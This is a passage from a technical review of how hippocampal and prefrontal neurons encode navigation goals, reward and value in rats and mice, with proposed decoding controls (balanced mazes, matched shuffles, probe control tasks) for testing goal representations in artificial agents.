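Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, measured where sweeps point on the Honeycomb maze. They decoded position from windows of a sixth of a theta cycle, found the longest outward run in each cycle, and took the direction from its start to its end. Five rats gave 137,651 sweeps. For each sweep they calculated its angle θ to the direction of the goal, to the direction of movement and to the direction of the head. They then measured how tightly each set of N angles clustered:

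R = (1/N) √[(Σ cos θ)² + (Σ sin θ)²]

R is 1 if all the angles are the same and 0 if they are evenly spread. If half the sweeps pointed straight at the goal and half at right angles to it, always on the same side, R would be 0.71. R doesn't show where the angles cluster, but here they centred close to 0°, so sweeps tended to point at the goal.

Sweeps clustered strongly around the goal direction, moderately around the movement direction and weakly around the head direction, all more than expected by chance. Yu and colleagues compared the strength of clustering (R) across the five rats and report p = 0.0016 for goal against movement. A paired test on five rats with their t value of 4.65 gives p of about 0.01, so the published p value looks too small, but the conclusion still holds.

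Movement and goal direction may still have been somewhat related on this maze, so the researchers also used a regression to subtract the part of sweep direction that depended on movement direction. The remaining sweep directions still clustered around the goal more than in shuffled data where movement no longer matched the goal (p < 0.001). Perhaps the clearest evidence comes from rats walking away from the goal. Their sweeps, measured along the line of movement, ran backward toward the goal, which could not happen if the signal simply ran ahead along the rat's path.

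The decoder could bias sweeps toward the goal if unusually many place cells had fields there. Yu and colleagues added up the cells' firing maps and found no such excess. The sweeps also did not result from goal-tuned cells firing faster. About 23% of the neurons were tuned to the goal's direction relative to the head, and these fired at about the same rate whether or not a sweep pointed at the goal. The sweep's direction seems to depend on the order in which cells fire.

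After the goal moved, sweeps pointed more toward the new goal than toward the old one. This rules out a permanent bias toward one part of the room, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from four rats and a one-sided test. The paper reports p = 0.022, while its t value of 2.75 corresponds to about 0.035. Moving the goal also moves the high-value locations, so the result doesn't show whether sweeps point toward the goal itself or toward higher value.

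Yu and colleagues then tested whether sweeps differed before correct and incorrect choices. They used the last five seconds of each waiting period, before the rat knew which platforms would rise, which gave 24,200 sweeps before correct choices and 7,938 before incorrect ones. Rats made more mistakes far from the goal, but sweeps also pointed at the goal more consistently from far away, so a raw comparison could hide a real difference. The researchers corrected for distance by regression in one analysis and by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect trials at each distance in another. In both analyses, sweeps clustered more tightly around the goal direction before correct choices (p = 0.031 and p = 0.014, one-sided). Sweep length did not differ.

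That is a correlation between goal-directed sweeps and good choices. Attention might improve both a rat's sweeps and its judgement without the sweeps affecting the choice.

### Two papers, the same five rats

The two Honeycomb papers are not independent. Yu and colleagues reanalysed the recordings that Ormond and O'Keefe had published, including the goal-switch sessions, and both Ormond and O'Keefe are co-authors of the reanalysis. Anything unusual about the five rats, the room or the choice of goal platforms would therefore affect both papers. Their agreement shows that the goal can be detected in these data with two methods of analysis, but not that other rats would have given the same data.

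The convergence sinks and the sweeps may not be separate phenomena. Yu and colleagues built a network model of place cells with an extra input, from outside the hippocampus, that supplies the direction of the goal. The model produced goal-directed sweeps, and many of its simulated cells also had sinks clustered around the goal, although nobody had tuned it to produce them. Yu and colleagues suggest that the goal signal comes from the retrosplenial cortex, an area toward the back of the brain, or the medial prefrontal cortex, but their recordings can't identify the source.

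Using the same data, Ormond and O'Keefe report that rats spent more time facing away from the goal before wrong choices, whereas Yu and colleagues report no significant difference in behaviour except in distance. The results may differ because the two analyses used different time windows. Yu and colleagues matched correct and incorrect choices for distance but not for heading, so heading could contribute to the effect they found. It probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because sweeps depend only weakly on heading, but matching for it would be easy and worthwhile.

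Yu and colleagues also analysed older recordings by Pfeiffer and Foster from four other rats in an open two-metre arena. These rats alternated between finding food at a random well and returning to a fixed home well. Across 85,210 sweeps, those on the way home again clustered more around the goal direction than around the movement direction. The goal effect was roughly half as strong when the rats were searching for the random well. This replicates the earlier result, but it is a weaker test because rats in an open arena mostly walk toward their goal.

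### Balancing goal and movement in an agent's maze

For an artificial agent, researchers can build the separation into the test mazes. The aim is a set of layouts in which the best first move is uncorrelated with the goal. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze, with one corridor leaving to the left and one to the right. The cheese is in the top left or top right corner. In the plain layout, each corridor leads to the corner on its own side. In the crossed layout, each winds around to the opposite corner. The best first move is then:

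| | Plain layout | Crossed layout |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese top left | Left | Right |
| Cheese top right | Right | Left |

The researchers run all four combinations equally often and record the activations at the first step, before the agent has moved, so its position is always the same. If they also clear its memory before each run, its past is the same too, which no rat experiment can achieve.

A unit that is active whenever the agent is about to go left predicts the cheese's corner perfectly in the plain layout. Across all four combinations, it predicts the corner correctly half the time, which is chance, while a unit that encodes the corner is correct every time. If three quarters of the mazes were plain, the first unit would be correct 75% of the time and could be mistaken for a noisy goal signal. The combinations therefore have to be exactly balanced, or the analysis has to correct for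 the imbalance by shuffling goal labels only among runs with the same first move.

Researchers can train the decoder on plain mazes and test it on crossed ones, or train it on both. In the first case, a decoder that relies on the first move will get every crossed maze wrong, while one that relies on the goal will get them right. Success is therefore strong evidence against the movement explanation, but failure is not strong evidence for it, because goal and movement were equally useful in training and the decoder may have learned to use movement even though the network represented both. Training on both layouts removes this problem, but the layout and the first move together determine the goal, so a flexible decoder could then work out the goal from a network that represented only those two. It makes sense to run both versions with a linear decoder and many different plain and crossed mazes,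 some held out for testing.

A simpler design puts the start on a ring-shaped corridor that leads to both corners, with a wall just to the left or right of the start. The first move depends only on the wall, and the cheese can be in either corner whichever way the agent moves. But the agent can make that move without knowing where the cheese is, so its activity may not yet represent the goal. In the crossed design, the agent needs to know the cheese's location from its first move.

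Balancing the best moves across mazes separates the goal from movement only if the agent actually makes those moves. An agent that always sets off toward the side where it sees the cheese will go left for the left corner in both layouts, so its goal and its movement will be as confounded as in the plain mazes. Researchers should therefore check that the agent solves the crossed mazes before they interpret its activations.

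## Separating the goal from reward and its value

On the Honeycomb maze, the food appeared on the goal platform, and our rat on the track drinks at the well it was running to. A neuron that fires at the well may therefore signal the drink, the expectation of a drink, how good the drink will be, or that the well is the goal.

Different manipulations separate these possibilities. If the experimenter withholds the water on one run, a neuron that responds to drinking should not fire, while one that responds to the expectation of a drink still should. Doubling the water should change the firing of a neuron that tracks value, but not that of a neuron that tracks the goal, as long as the rat still runs to well 8. Moving the water to another well is less informative because the reward, expectation, value and goal all move with it, but it does separate all four from the original location. Most experiments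 have started with this manipulation.

### Cells that follow a moved reward

In *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, Gauthier and Tank (2018) had mice run through a virtual corridor with patterned walls while a microscope recorded the fluorescence of hippocampal neurons, which brighten when they fire. A tube by the mouth delivered water when the mouse reached 366 cm. In alternating blocks, the water came at 166 cm instead, but the walls stayed the same. For most cells with a firing field in both conditions, the field stayed in the same place or moved apparently at random. But 4.2% of these cells, or 0.8% of the 19,618 cells recorded, fired near the reward at both locations.

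Five other mice alternated between two corridors with different walls. Place fields changed almost completely between the corridors, but the same cells produced the surplus of fields near the reward in both. In a statistical fit, these cells accounted for the whole surplus (95% confidence interval 99.6% to 100%).

About a third of the reward-following cells fired before the water came in both conditions, so the water can't have triggered them. The slowing and licking that mice do before a reward don't explain the firing either. When mice paused elsewhere on the track, the cells stayed at baseline. After the water arrived, licking more than quadrupled while the cells' activity fell by nearly half.

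Sometimes a mouse slowed and licked at the location that gave water only in the other blocks. The cells were then less than half as active as they were before the current reward, although the mouse moved in much the same way. Gauthier and Tank conclude that the cells reflect an internal state rather than the movements. That seems right, but the result also makes it harder to call them goal cells. A mouse that licks at the wrong location apparently expects water there, so a cell that encodes the current goal should be fully active. So should a cell that encodes expected reward, unless the mouse was less confident on those occasions, which we can't judge from its licking. The mice also had no choice of destination, because they had to run past both locations on every lap and the water came automatically.

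O'Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, argue that hippocampal responses to odours, objects and rewards almost always turn out to depend on the animal's location when researchers test them in more than one place. In their table of experiments, Gauthier and Tank's is one of the few exceptions.

### Before, during and after the reward

The hippocampus may receive its information about reward from the lateral entorhinal cortex, one of its main sources of input. Issa, Radvansky and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward*, imaged 14,489 active neurons in this region in mice on a virtual track. Nearly half of the neurons tuned to position fired most within 40 cm of the unmarked reward location, with separate groups firing before and after it. Another group, 13.7% of all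 active neurons, fired when the water reward arrived, compared with only 3.1% in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies mainly spatial information.

After about 40 laps, the experimenters moved the water without any signal, for example from 2.3 m to 1.5 m. Cells that had fired before the old reward fired before the new one 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, and cells that had fired after the old reward fired after the new one 2.4 times as often. Suppressing the area with light disrupted learning of the new location, but that doesn't show which of these groups of cells matter, if any.

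Averaged over many laps, the activity of the cells that fired before the reward climbed steadily until the water came, as a value signal would. On single laps, however, the population often jumped from inactive to active at a different point each time, and averaging such jumps produces a smooth ramp. A single step explained 44% of the variance within laps, though some real ramping remained. The timing of the jumps correlated closely with when the mouse slowed down. Interpreting a ramp in averaged activity as value therefore requires checking single runs first.

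### Position relative to reward

Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, looked for cells whose firing follows the reward's location even when the animal is much further away from it. Eleven mice ran along a 450 cm virtual track and got sugar water for licking inside a hidden 50 cm zone. The experimenters moved the zone seven times over two weeks, and changed the track at the same time as one of those moves.

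If the reward zone moves from 100 cm to 250 cm, a cell that fired at 200 cm and is tied to the reward should now fire at 350 cm. To find such cells, the researchers treated the track as a circle and measured where each cell fired relative to the start of the zone, before and after the move. More cells kept the same relative position than random reshuffling would produce. Under stricter criteria, 13.7% of place cells counted as reward-relative at the first move and 19.4% at the last. About 21% kept their field at the same location on the track.

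The researchers also trained a decoder to estimate the mouse's position relative to the reward from laps before the reward moved, then tested it on laps after the move. It beat chance only when it used the reward-relative cells, from about 105 cm before the start of the zone to 153 cm beyond it. A cell that fires a metre and a half past the zone isn't responding to the water or to its imminent arrival. These cells also don't simply measure the distance run since the last drink. The mice passed through a grey stretch of varying length between laps, and the length of that stretch did not predict how firing shifted on the next lap for about 93% of the cells.

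These cells appear to mark positions in the lap relative to the reward, similar to neurons tuned to progress toward any goal. But the mice drank in the same zone they were trying to reach, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the cells are anchored to the goal or to the drink.

Whether the same cells follow the reward when it moves seems to depend on where in the hippocampus one records. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* reports that activity in dorsal CA1 rose before the reward, but in different cells when the reward moved. Further down, in intermediate CA1, the same cells became active before several reward locations. When one records also matters. In *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues followed mice for several weeks and found that the hippocampal representation of reward became predictive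 as the mice learned the task. A recording from the first week could therefore lead to a different classification from one made a month later.

### A goal with the food somewhere else

In 2007 Vincent Hok and colleagues reported a task that separates the goal from the place where the rat eats. The rat walks to an unmarked zone in a round arena and waits there for two seconds. An overhead dispenser then drops a pellet, which rolls to an unpredictable spot, and the rat has to find it. The search takes the rat all over the arena, so the experimenters can also map its place fields properly.

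While the rats waited, place cells with fields elsewhere in the arena fired extra spikes. O'Keefe and Krupic put the proportion of such cells at 84%. The rats weren't eating, so the spikes can't be a response to food, but they might reflect the rats expecting a pellet.

Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2019), in *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*, therefore varied the number of pellets. Their six rats could choose freely between two unmarked zones, each 20 cm across. In the first 16-minute session of a day, both zones released one pellet. In the second, one zone released either none or three, depending on the day. The zones were then equal again, and in the last session they swapped roles. The rats could discover these changes only from the pellets, and they spent more time at the better zone. While they waited, they moved at about the same speed whatever the zone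 was worth, so speed is unlikely to explain any difference in firing.

The researchers recorded 104 place cells. When each zone released one pellet, cells without a field at the zone fired at a median of 0.22 Hz in the right zone and 0.33 Hz in the left, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 Hz in control zones of the same size. Firing also increased during the two-second wait. But it did not differ significantly between the better and the worse zone, whether the choice was one pellet against none or three against one. Firing rose during the wait even in the zone that released nothing, which is hard to explain as expectation of food, although a rat that had found pellets there half an hour earlier may still have expected some.

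When the number of pellets changed, 25% of the cells tested with three pellets and 17.5% of those tested with none changed their firing at least once. But none of the 29 cells recorded repeatedly in either comparison changed in the same direction in most of its sessions. Duvelle and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had reported value coding in similar proportions of cells, and that such changes could be ordinary drift in firing rates. Those experiments also used simpler mazes in which the rats ate at the goal, so the difference in results may come from the task. Either way, testing each neuron only once makes it easy to mistake drift for value coding.

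The evidence that value has no effect is fairly weak. A non-significant difference doesn't prove equality, and some comparisons used only 19 or 24 cells. When a zone released nothing, firing fell slightly less sharply after the wait, and the theta rhythm was slightly faster than in the one-pellet zone, at 7.9 against 7.7 Hz. The researchers suggest that the missing sound of the dispenser might explain the firing, and that the rats may have been preparing to go to the other zone instead of searching for a pellet.

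It is also unclear how much information about the goal the extra spikes carry. On average, cells fired about as much in one goal zone as in the other, and there were too few of these spikes to analyse cell by cell. The spikes might mark a place as a goal without identifying which goal it is. They might also reflect waiting, since the rats had no reason to stand for two seconds in a control zone.

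### Replayed paths and the preferred outcome

When a rat rests, its place cells sometimes fire in rapid bursts, in an order that corresponds to a path through the maze. Neuroscientists call this replay. In an experiment with four rats, the replayed paths led away from what the rats currently wanted, contrary to what one might expect.

In one experiment, rats could choose between food in the left arm of a T-maze and water in the right arm. The experimenters restricted food before some sessions and water before others, which changes what each outcome is worth to the rat, much as outcome devaluation does. The rats shifted their choices toward the one they had been deprived of, but replay shifted toward the other arm. The shift in replay was already present in the rest period before a session, so that day's runs can't have caused it, and running the maze didn't reverse it. In 13 of 15 switches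 between hunger and thirst, replay before the session moved in the opposite direction to the rats' choices.

A decoder can correctly identify an arm of the maze from a rat's hippocampal activity even when the rat prefers the other arm, so a researcher can't assume the decoded arm is the rat's goal.

Replay responds to the size of rewards. *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* reports that when one end of a familiar track gave more reward than the other, the rate of reverse replay at that end rose from 0.0033 to 0.0128 events per second. But the cause may be reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, rather than reward itself. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* notes that most of the relevant experiments did not separate the two. The effect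 also does not require the hippocampus to store values. In the model described in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, rewarded events leave stronger memories.

### Value and distance in an agent

For an artificial agent, we can write down exactly how value gets mixed up with the goal. Suppose an agent receives a single reward R when it reaches the cheese, nothing before that, and the episode then ends. If the cheese is d steps away along the path the agent takes, only one term of the value sum is left:

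V = Rγᵈ

The logarithm of value is log V = log R + d log γ, where R is the reward, d is the distance to the goal and γ is the discount factor. If R is the same across runs, value and distance determine each other, so no analysis of those runs can distinguish a unit that tracks value from one that tracks distance.

Neurons can present the same problem. In *Hippocampal CA1 activity correlated with the distance to the goal*, Spiers, Olafsdottir and Lever (2017) recorded 385 cells in three rats that ran to one of two buried food wells. Activity was higher when the goal was further away, and the rats navigated better in sessions where this relation was stronger. Value is lower further from the goal, but a linear decoder can give such cells negative weights and read out value quite well. Its output would still not show which of the two wells the rat was heading for.

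Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. Cheese worth 1 in the left corner, five steps away, gives a value of 0.59. The same cheese five steps away in the right corner also gives 0.59, although the agent is going somewhere else. If the cheese in the left corner is worth 2, the value doubles to 1.18, although the agent is still going to the left corner. If that cheese is twelve steps away instead of five, the value drops to 0.56.

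This suggests two manipulations. In the equal-distance test, the investigator keeps R and d fixed and changes the corner. In the changed-reward test, the corner and d stay fixed and R changes. Four kinds of unit would respond as follows:

| What the unit tracks | Equal distance, other corner | Same corner, reward doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the cheese | No change | No change |
| Value | No change | Changes |
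| Value available in the left corner | Changes | Changes |
| Which corner is the goal | Changes | No change |

Neither test is enough by itself, because a unit that encodes distance passes the changed-reward test and a unit that tracks the value available in one particular corner passes the equal-distance test. Units will often mix several of these variables, so it makes sense to apply the tests to a whole layer as well. One can train a decoder to identify the corner from the layer's activity on runs with a reward of 1, then test it on runs with a reward of 2. Sosa and colleagues similarly trained their decoder before the reward moved and tested it afterwards.

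The equal-distance test needs equal path lengths, not equal straight-line distances, and the first moves have to be balanced as in the crossed mazes described earlier. A cost per step, like the one Brown and Young's agents paid, does no harm. With a cost c per step, the value becomes

V = Rγᵈ − c(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and c at 0.1, cheese worth 1 that is five steps away now has a value of 0.18. Cheese worth 2 at the same distance has a value of 0.77, so doubling the reward more than quadruples the value. But two corners at the same distance with the same reward still have the same value.

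The changed-reward test is harder to run because, as with devaluation, the agent needs a way to learn that the reward has changed. If it can't learn this, the investigator can train it with two rewards, for example yellow cheese worth 1 and orange cheese worth 2. A unit might then respond to the colour rather than the value, so the investigator should train a second agent with the values swapped.

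If both corners contain cheese, changing a reward may also change where the agent goes. Suppose both corners are five steps away, and the reward is 2 on the left and 1 on the right. Raising the right-hand reward to 4 should send the agent to the right, which changes both the goal and the value. Raising the left-hand reward to 4 instead changes only the value. The investigator should still check where the agent went.

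### Agents with a separate value output

Many agents have two outputs, one for the policy and one for an estimate of value. This design is called actor–critic. During training, the algorithm compares the value estimate with what happens next:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the state after the action. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than the network had estimated, and training makes the action more likely. After training, removing the value output does not change the agent's behaviour, even though the layers that feed both outputs may contain a lot of information about value. A unit in those layers may therefore predict value very well without influencing where the agent goes.

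The value output shows an investigator the network's own estimate, which can differ from the true value. If the network estimates 0.62 for the left corner and 0.55 for the right when both should be 0.59, a decoder could tell the corners apart from value alone, and the equal-distance test would give a false positive. An investigator can avoid this by comparing runs on which the network's estimates match.

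If the value output is a weighted sum of the activations h in the layer before it, V = w·h + b, one can also remove the part of the activations that it uses:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The value output now equals b on every run. If a decoder trained on h′ can still identify the corner, it doesn't depend on the value output's estimate. The layer may still contain other information related to value, such as distance, so this test only supplements the equal-distance test.

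Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, simulated an actor–critic agent whose layers imitate the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus. Its place-like units feed a successor representation, a map M of how often the agent can expect to visit each place from where it is now. In the standard form, later visits count for less, and the value is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

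where the sum runs over all places s′. With a single reward at the end of the path, M(s, goal) is γᵈ, so this is the earlier formula again, with the prediction of where the agent will go separated from the reward it will find there. Doubling the reward changes R and V but leaves M alone, provided that the agent keeps taking the same path. A map of this kind would fit Duvelle's finding that place cells ignored the number of pellets. The simulated agent is less clear-cut, because on a linear track its inputs include 600 reward cells modelled on those that Issa and colleagues found, and its place-like units gather near the reward as a result. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki built those reward cells in by hand, so the model doesn't show that a trained agent would develop them.

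A unit that carries M(s, left corner) would pass both tests, because it changes when the cheese moves to the right corner and doesn't change when the reward doubles. A unit that predicts a visit to a corridor square would also pass if the agent crosses that square only on its way to the left corner. To distinguish the two, the test mazes need several routes to each corner that share only the start and the corner itself.

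## Decoding the destination and ruling out correlated variables

A decoder trained to identify a rat's destination may be using activity that signals only which way the rat is running or how far it has to go. Most of the controls that Basu and colleagues used to guard against this carry over to artificial networks.

### Ten identical wells in near darkness

The wells on the track were 20 cm apart and looked alike, and the only light came from computer monitors in the next room. To get water, a rat had to keep licking at the correct well for one to two seconds, depending on the session. After at least six correct visits in a row, the water moved to another pair of wells. Lights under all ten wells signaled the change but not the new location, and the new wells already held some water for the rat to find. The researchers excluded these changeover trials from their analysis.

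The recordings covered 2,927 orbitofrontal neurons in 18 sessions from four rats, and each session used six to ten of the wells. About 81% of the neurons were tuned to position on the track to some degree. In 87% of these, the tuning also depended on how much of the journey the rat had completed. A neuron that fired when a journey ended at well 6 might therefore fire much less when the rat ran past well 6 on its way to well 8.

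### Arriving at a well and running past it

The first decoder identified the well the rat was licking. It used linear discriminant analysis, which treats the firing rates of all the neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The points recorded at each well form a cloud, and the method places flat boundaries between the clouds. It then assigns a new point a probability for each well, based on where the point falls relative to those boundaries.

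Basu and colleagues trained this decoder on activity from 0.5 s before the first lick to 3 s after it, and tested it on held-out runs. They also excluded the run before each tested run from training, presumably because it ends with the same stay at a well that begins the tested run. The decoder beat chance from 1.7 s before the first lick to 6 s after. Water came at least a second after the first lick, so drinking can't explain the decoder's success before then. A general expectation of water can't explain it either, since that should be about the same at every well.

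If the neurons signalled only location, the same decoder should identify wells while the rat was running over them. It did significantly worse during running (p = 0.0002 across the 18 sessions). Running differs from standing still in many ways, so a decoder trained mostly on a stationary rat might fail for that reason alone. But a decoder trained on the rat's position during running also performed poorly, which makes an ordinary position code less likely.

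The researchers also trained the decoder on runs that reached a particular well from one side only, then tested it on arrivals from the other side. Separately, they trained it without any runs between one pair of wells, but kept runs that reached the same wells from other starting points. The decoder still identified the destination well in both cases.

Leaving out whole pairs also guards against slow drift in the neurons' firing. In a session with four blocks and eight wells, two per block, a decoder could use the drift to identify the block and narrow eight wells down to two. It would score 50%, against a naive chance level of 12.5%, even if the neurons didn't encode the well at all. The decoder would fail on a pair left out of training, because it would have learned to associate those wells with other parts of the session.

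These tests with unseen directions and pairs concern the well the rat had reached. Basu and colleagues used other controls for the well it was about to run to.

### The switch before the run

To decode the destination, the researchers trained a second decoder on two short periods of each run, one from 0.5 s before to 0.5 s after the rat set off, and one from 0.5 s before to 1 s after its first lick on arrival. They labelled both periods with the destination, assuming that the same activity pattern represents a well before the run and at the end of it. Some evidence supported this assumption, since 83% of the neurons selective for the upcoming well were also selective for the well being licked.

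The well where a rat is standing often predicts its destination. In a session with the pairs 1–6 and 3–8, every correct run from well 1 ends at well 6, so a decoder could predict the destination from activity that signals only the starting well. Training on both periods also makes this hard, because activity typical of being at well 1 is labeled 6 before the rat leaves and 1 when it comes back.

On single runs, the decoded well jumped from the start to the destination around the time the rat set off, and then mostly stayed there. On average, the activity indicated the starting well until 0.7 s before movement and the destination from 1.1 s before. Jumps at slightly different moments on different runs could produce this overlap, so it does not necessarily mean that the neurons represented both wells at once. Throughout the run, the decoder assigned lower probabilities to the wells next to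 the start and the destination than to the destination itself. The decoded well also did not move through the wells in between, as it would in a hippocampal theta sweep.

The 1.1 s figure is probably less exact than it looks. The researchers smoothed the firing rates with a 250 ms Gaussian kernel, which spreads activity a little backward in time, and they tested every tenth of a second separately. These choices are unlikely to make the signal appear a full second too early, but the true switch may come somewhat later.

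The selection of neurons is a further weakness. A neuron qualified for the decoder if its firing differed between wells at p < 0.05 in at least one of 26 time bins. If the bins were independent, 74% of neurons with no selectivity would qualify. Smoothing makes neighbouring bins similar, so the true share is lower. Including these neurons only adds noise, but selecting neurons with the same runs that later test the decoder would bias the result. The selected neurons would already fit the true labels of those runs, which would raise the real score more than the chance level. Basu and colleagues describe the selection as a step before the decoding, so it may well have used those runs. Repeating the selection within each training set would show whether this inflated the score.

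### Matched shuffles

Suppose a rat always starts at well 5 and runs equally often to wells 1, 3, 7 and 9, and the recorded neurons signal only whether it is running left or right. A decoder can use that signal to narrow the destination to two wells, 1 and 3 on the left or 7 and 9 on the right, and will be right half the time. That is twice the 25% expected from picking one of the four wells at random, so a researcher could mistake the direction signal for a destination code.

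An ordinary shuffle doesn't expose the mistake because it redistributes the destination labels among all the runs. This breaks the link between activity and both direction and destination, so the score falls to 25%. In a matched shuffle, the researcher exchanges labels only among runs in the same direction. A run to well 1 may have the label 3, but never 7 or 9. A decoder trained on these labels can still learn that leftward activity goes with wells 1 and 3, so it still scores 50%. The correct chance level is therefore 50%, and the original score of 50% isn't evidence of a destination code.

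Basu and colleagues calculated five chance levels. For the first, they shuffled the well labels freely. For each of the other four, they shuffled labels only among runs that were alike in direction, speed, acceleration or length (the number of wells to cover). For speed and acceleration, they used the values when the rat set off and split the runs at the median. They repeated each shuffle 100 times in each session. To get each chance level across all 18 sessions, they drew one shuffled result from each session, averaged the 18 values, and repeated this 1,000 times. The chance level was the value that only 5% of these averages exceeded. At every moment, they compared the real score with the highest of the five levels. This procedure treats the sessions as independent, so it supports a conclusion about these four rats better than one about rats in general.

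Taking the highest level protects against each variable separately, but not against combinations. In the example, wells 3 and 7 are two wells away from the start, and wells 1 and 9 are four away:

| What the neurons signal | True labels | Shuffled freely | Shuffled within direction | Shuffled within length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Length | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
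| Direction and length | 100% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Destination | 100% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows are identical, so neurons that signal direction and length together would pass as destination neurons. Shuffling destination labels among runs with the same direction and length doesn't help here, because only one destination lies four wells to the left, which leaves no other label to exchange. The rat needs to start from more wells. For example, a run of four wells to the right ends at well 9 if the rat starts from well 5, and at well 7 if it starts from well 3. The researcher can then exchange labels between these runs, and neurons that signal only direction and length won't distinguish them. Basu and colleagues used enough pairs of wells that their data probably contain such runs, so this shuffle might be possible.

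Splitting runs at the median speed is also rather coarse. Within the faster half, the very fastest runs may go to the farthest well. Shuffling the destination labels within that half breaks this link, so neurons that signal speed could still predict the destination better than the chance level meant to account for speed. Basu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with quartiles. Researchers can avoid this problem more easily with an artificial agent, because its actions and path lengths are discrete and they can generate as many runs as each group needs.

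### Posture

Before a rat sets off, it may already be turning its head or leaning toward its destination, and none of the five chance levels accounts for posture.

Böhm and Lee (2020), in *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, show how much controlling for correlated variables can matter. Lights guided a rat to one of three goals. The rat then had to find the correct starting port out of three and hold its nose there for about three seconds. After that, one of three bridges rose, and the rat had to cross it and return to the same goal. The experimenters varied start, goal and bridge independently, which gave 27 combinations. The rats chose correctly 77% of the time, so they evidently remembered the goal, but during the wait they couldn't know which way they would have to run.

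The researchers recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of three rats and analysed 97, 84 and 68 neurons. While a rat was at a goal, they could correctly identify that goal from its neural activity in 94% of trials. During the wait, they could decode the rat's starting port, but none of the four kinds of classifier they tried could decode the goal it was remembering. At other times they could decode the remembered goal, but they could decode it equally well, and with a very similar time course, from the position of two small lights on the rat's head. The wait, when neural decoding of the goal failed, was also the only period when they could not decode the goal from head position.

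This doesn't contradict Basu and colleagues, who recorded in a different area and whose rats knew their route in advance. It does suggest an easy extra control: training a decoder on the tracking data alone. If that decoder can predict the goal, the neurons may still represent it, since a rat aiming for a well will turn toward it. The researcher then has to check whether adding neural activity to the tracking data improves the prediction.

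Checking neurons one by one can miss movement signals that a decoder picks up by pooling hundreds of neurons. *How Much Does Movement and Location Encoding Impact Prefrontal Cortex Activity?* reports that limb movements, poses and locations had little effect on individual medial prefrontal neurons in freely moving rats but were prominent in the activity of the whole recorded group.

### Runs to the wrong well

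Suppose the water is at wells 3 and 8, but a rat leaves well 3 and runs to well 6, which belonged to the previous pair. Activity that signals where the rat is trying to go should indicate well 6, while activity that signals the correct well, the current block or the usual run from well 3 should still indicate well 8. On correct runs, all of these predict well 8, so only errors can distinguish the rat's intended destination from the other variables.

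Basu and colleagues trained their destination decoder on correct runs and applied it to the beginning of error runs. It predicted which wrong well the rat would visit about as accurately as it predicted the destination on correct runs. This is strong evidence that the activity reflects the goal the rat is pursuing, whether or not that goal is rewarded. It also makes drift an unlikely explanation, because a decoder that only detected the block would have predicted one of the two wells giving water at the time.

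In near darkness, a rat might aim for well 8 but stop at well 7 because it has misjudged its position. Its activity at the start should then indicate well 8, and labelling the run as well 7 would be a mistake. Since the decoder did about as well on errors as on correct runs, most of the errors tested were probably wrong choices of well rather than misjudged positions. However, the decoder could only output wells from its training data, so the test covers only errors to wells that were correct destinations elsewhere in the session.

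A rat that runs to well 6 by mistake probably expects water there, so errors of this kind can't show whether the activity represents the rat's destination or the place where it expects water. Direction can also interfere, because a direction signal alone will favour the wrong well if the correct one is on the opposite side of the rat. Errors in the correct direction, such as stopping at well 6 on the way from well 3 to well 8, avoid this problem, and so would applying the matched shuffles to error runs.

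The researchers also tested whether the activity at departure already contained what was needed to produce the later activity. Individual neurons changed their firing a great deal during a run, so no fixed pattern stood for a well from start to finish. The population went through a similar sequence of changes on every run, while runs to different wells stayed apart. To model this, the researchers first extracted the part of the activity that depended on the destination, then estimated each step from the one before:

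x(t) = x(t − 1) + x(t − 1)A

Here x is the activity of all the neurons and A is a matrix fitted to correct runs, separately for each half second. The matrix is the same for every destination, so simulated runs to different destinations can differ only because of the activity at departure. When the researchers started the simulation with activity from the start of error runs, the simulated activity came to indicate the wrong well that the rat later reached.

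An error test must use activity from before the rat discovers its mistake. Steiner and Redish (2012), in *The Road Not Taken*, recorded orbitofrontal neurons in rats that sometimes arrived at a site and found no reward. Activity representing reward at that site fell, and the neurons then represented the site that would have been rewarded. A decoder applied a few seconds too late could therefore indicate the correct site even if the activity had indicated the wrong one throughout the run.

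*New information triggers prospective codes to adapt for flexible navigation* compared correct and incorrect trials after a cue told animals to switch to a new goal. After the researchers used regression to remove differences related to speed and turning, the hippocampal signal for the new goal was still weaker when the animals failed to switch (p = 0.0025), as expected of a signal for the goal being pursued. But the difference was small and highly variable, and it was only a difference in strength, whereas Basu and colleagues could predict which wrong well the rat would visit.

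An artificial agent makes the equivalent of an error when it runs to something other than the rewarded object, such as the top right corner when the cheese is elsewhere. A researcher can label each run by where the cheese was or by where the agent went, and the two labels differ only on these runs. If a decoder trained on successful runs indicates the corner at the start of an unsuccessful one, its output follows the goal the agent is pursuing rather than the location of the cheese.

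### Control tasks and other checks on probes

A decoder may also mislead by learning the task itself, a problem that machine-learning researchers have paid more attention to. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

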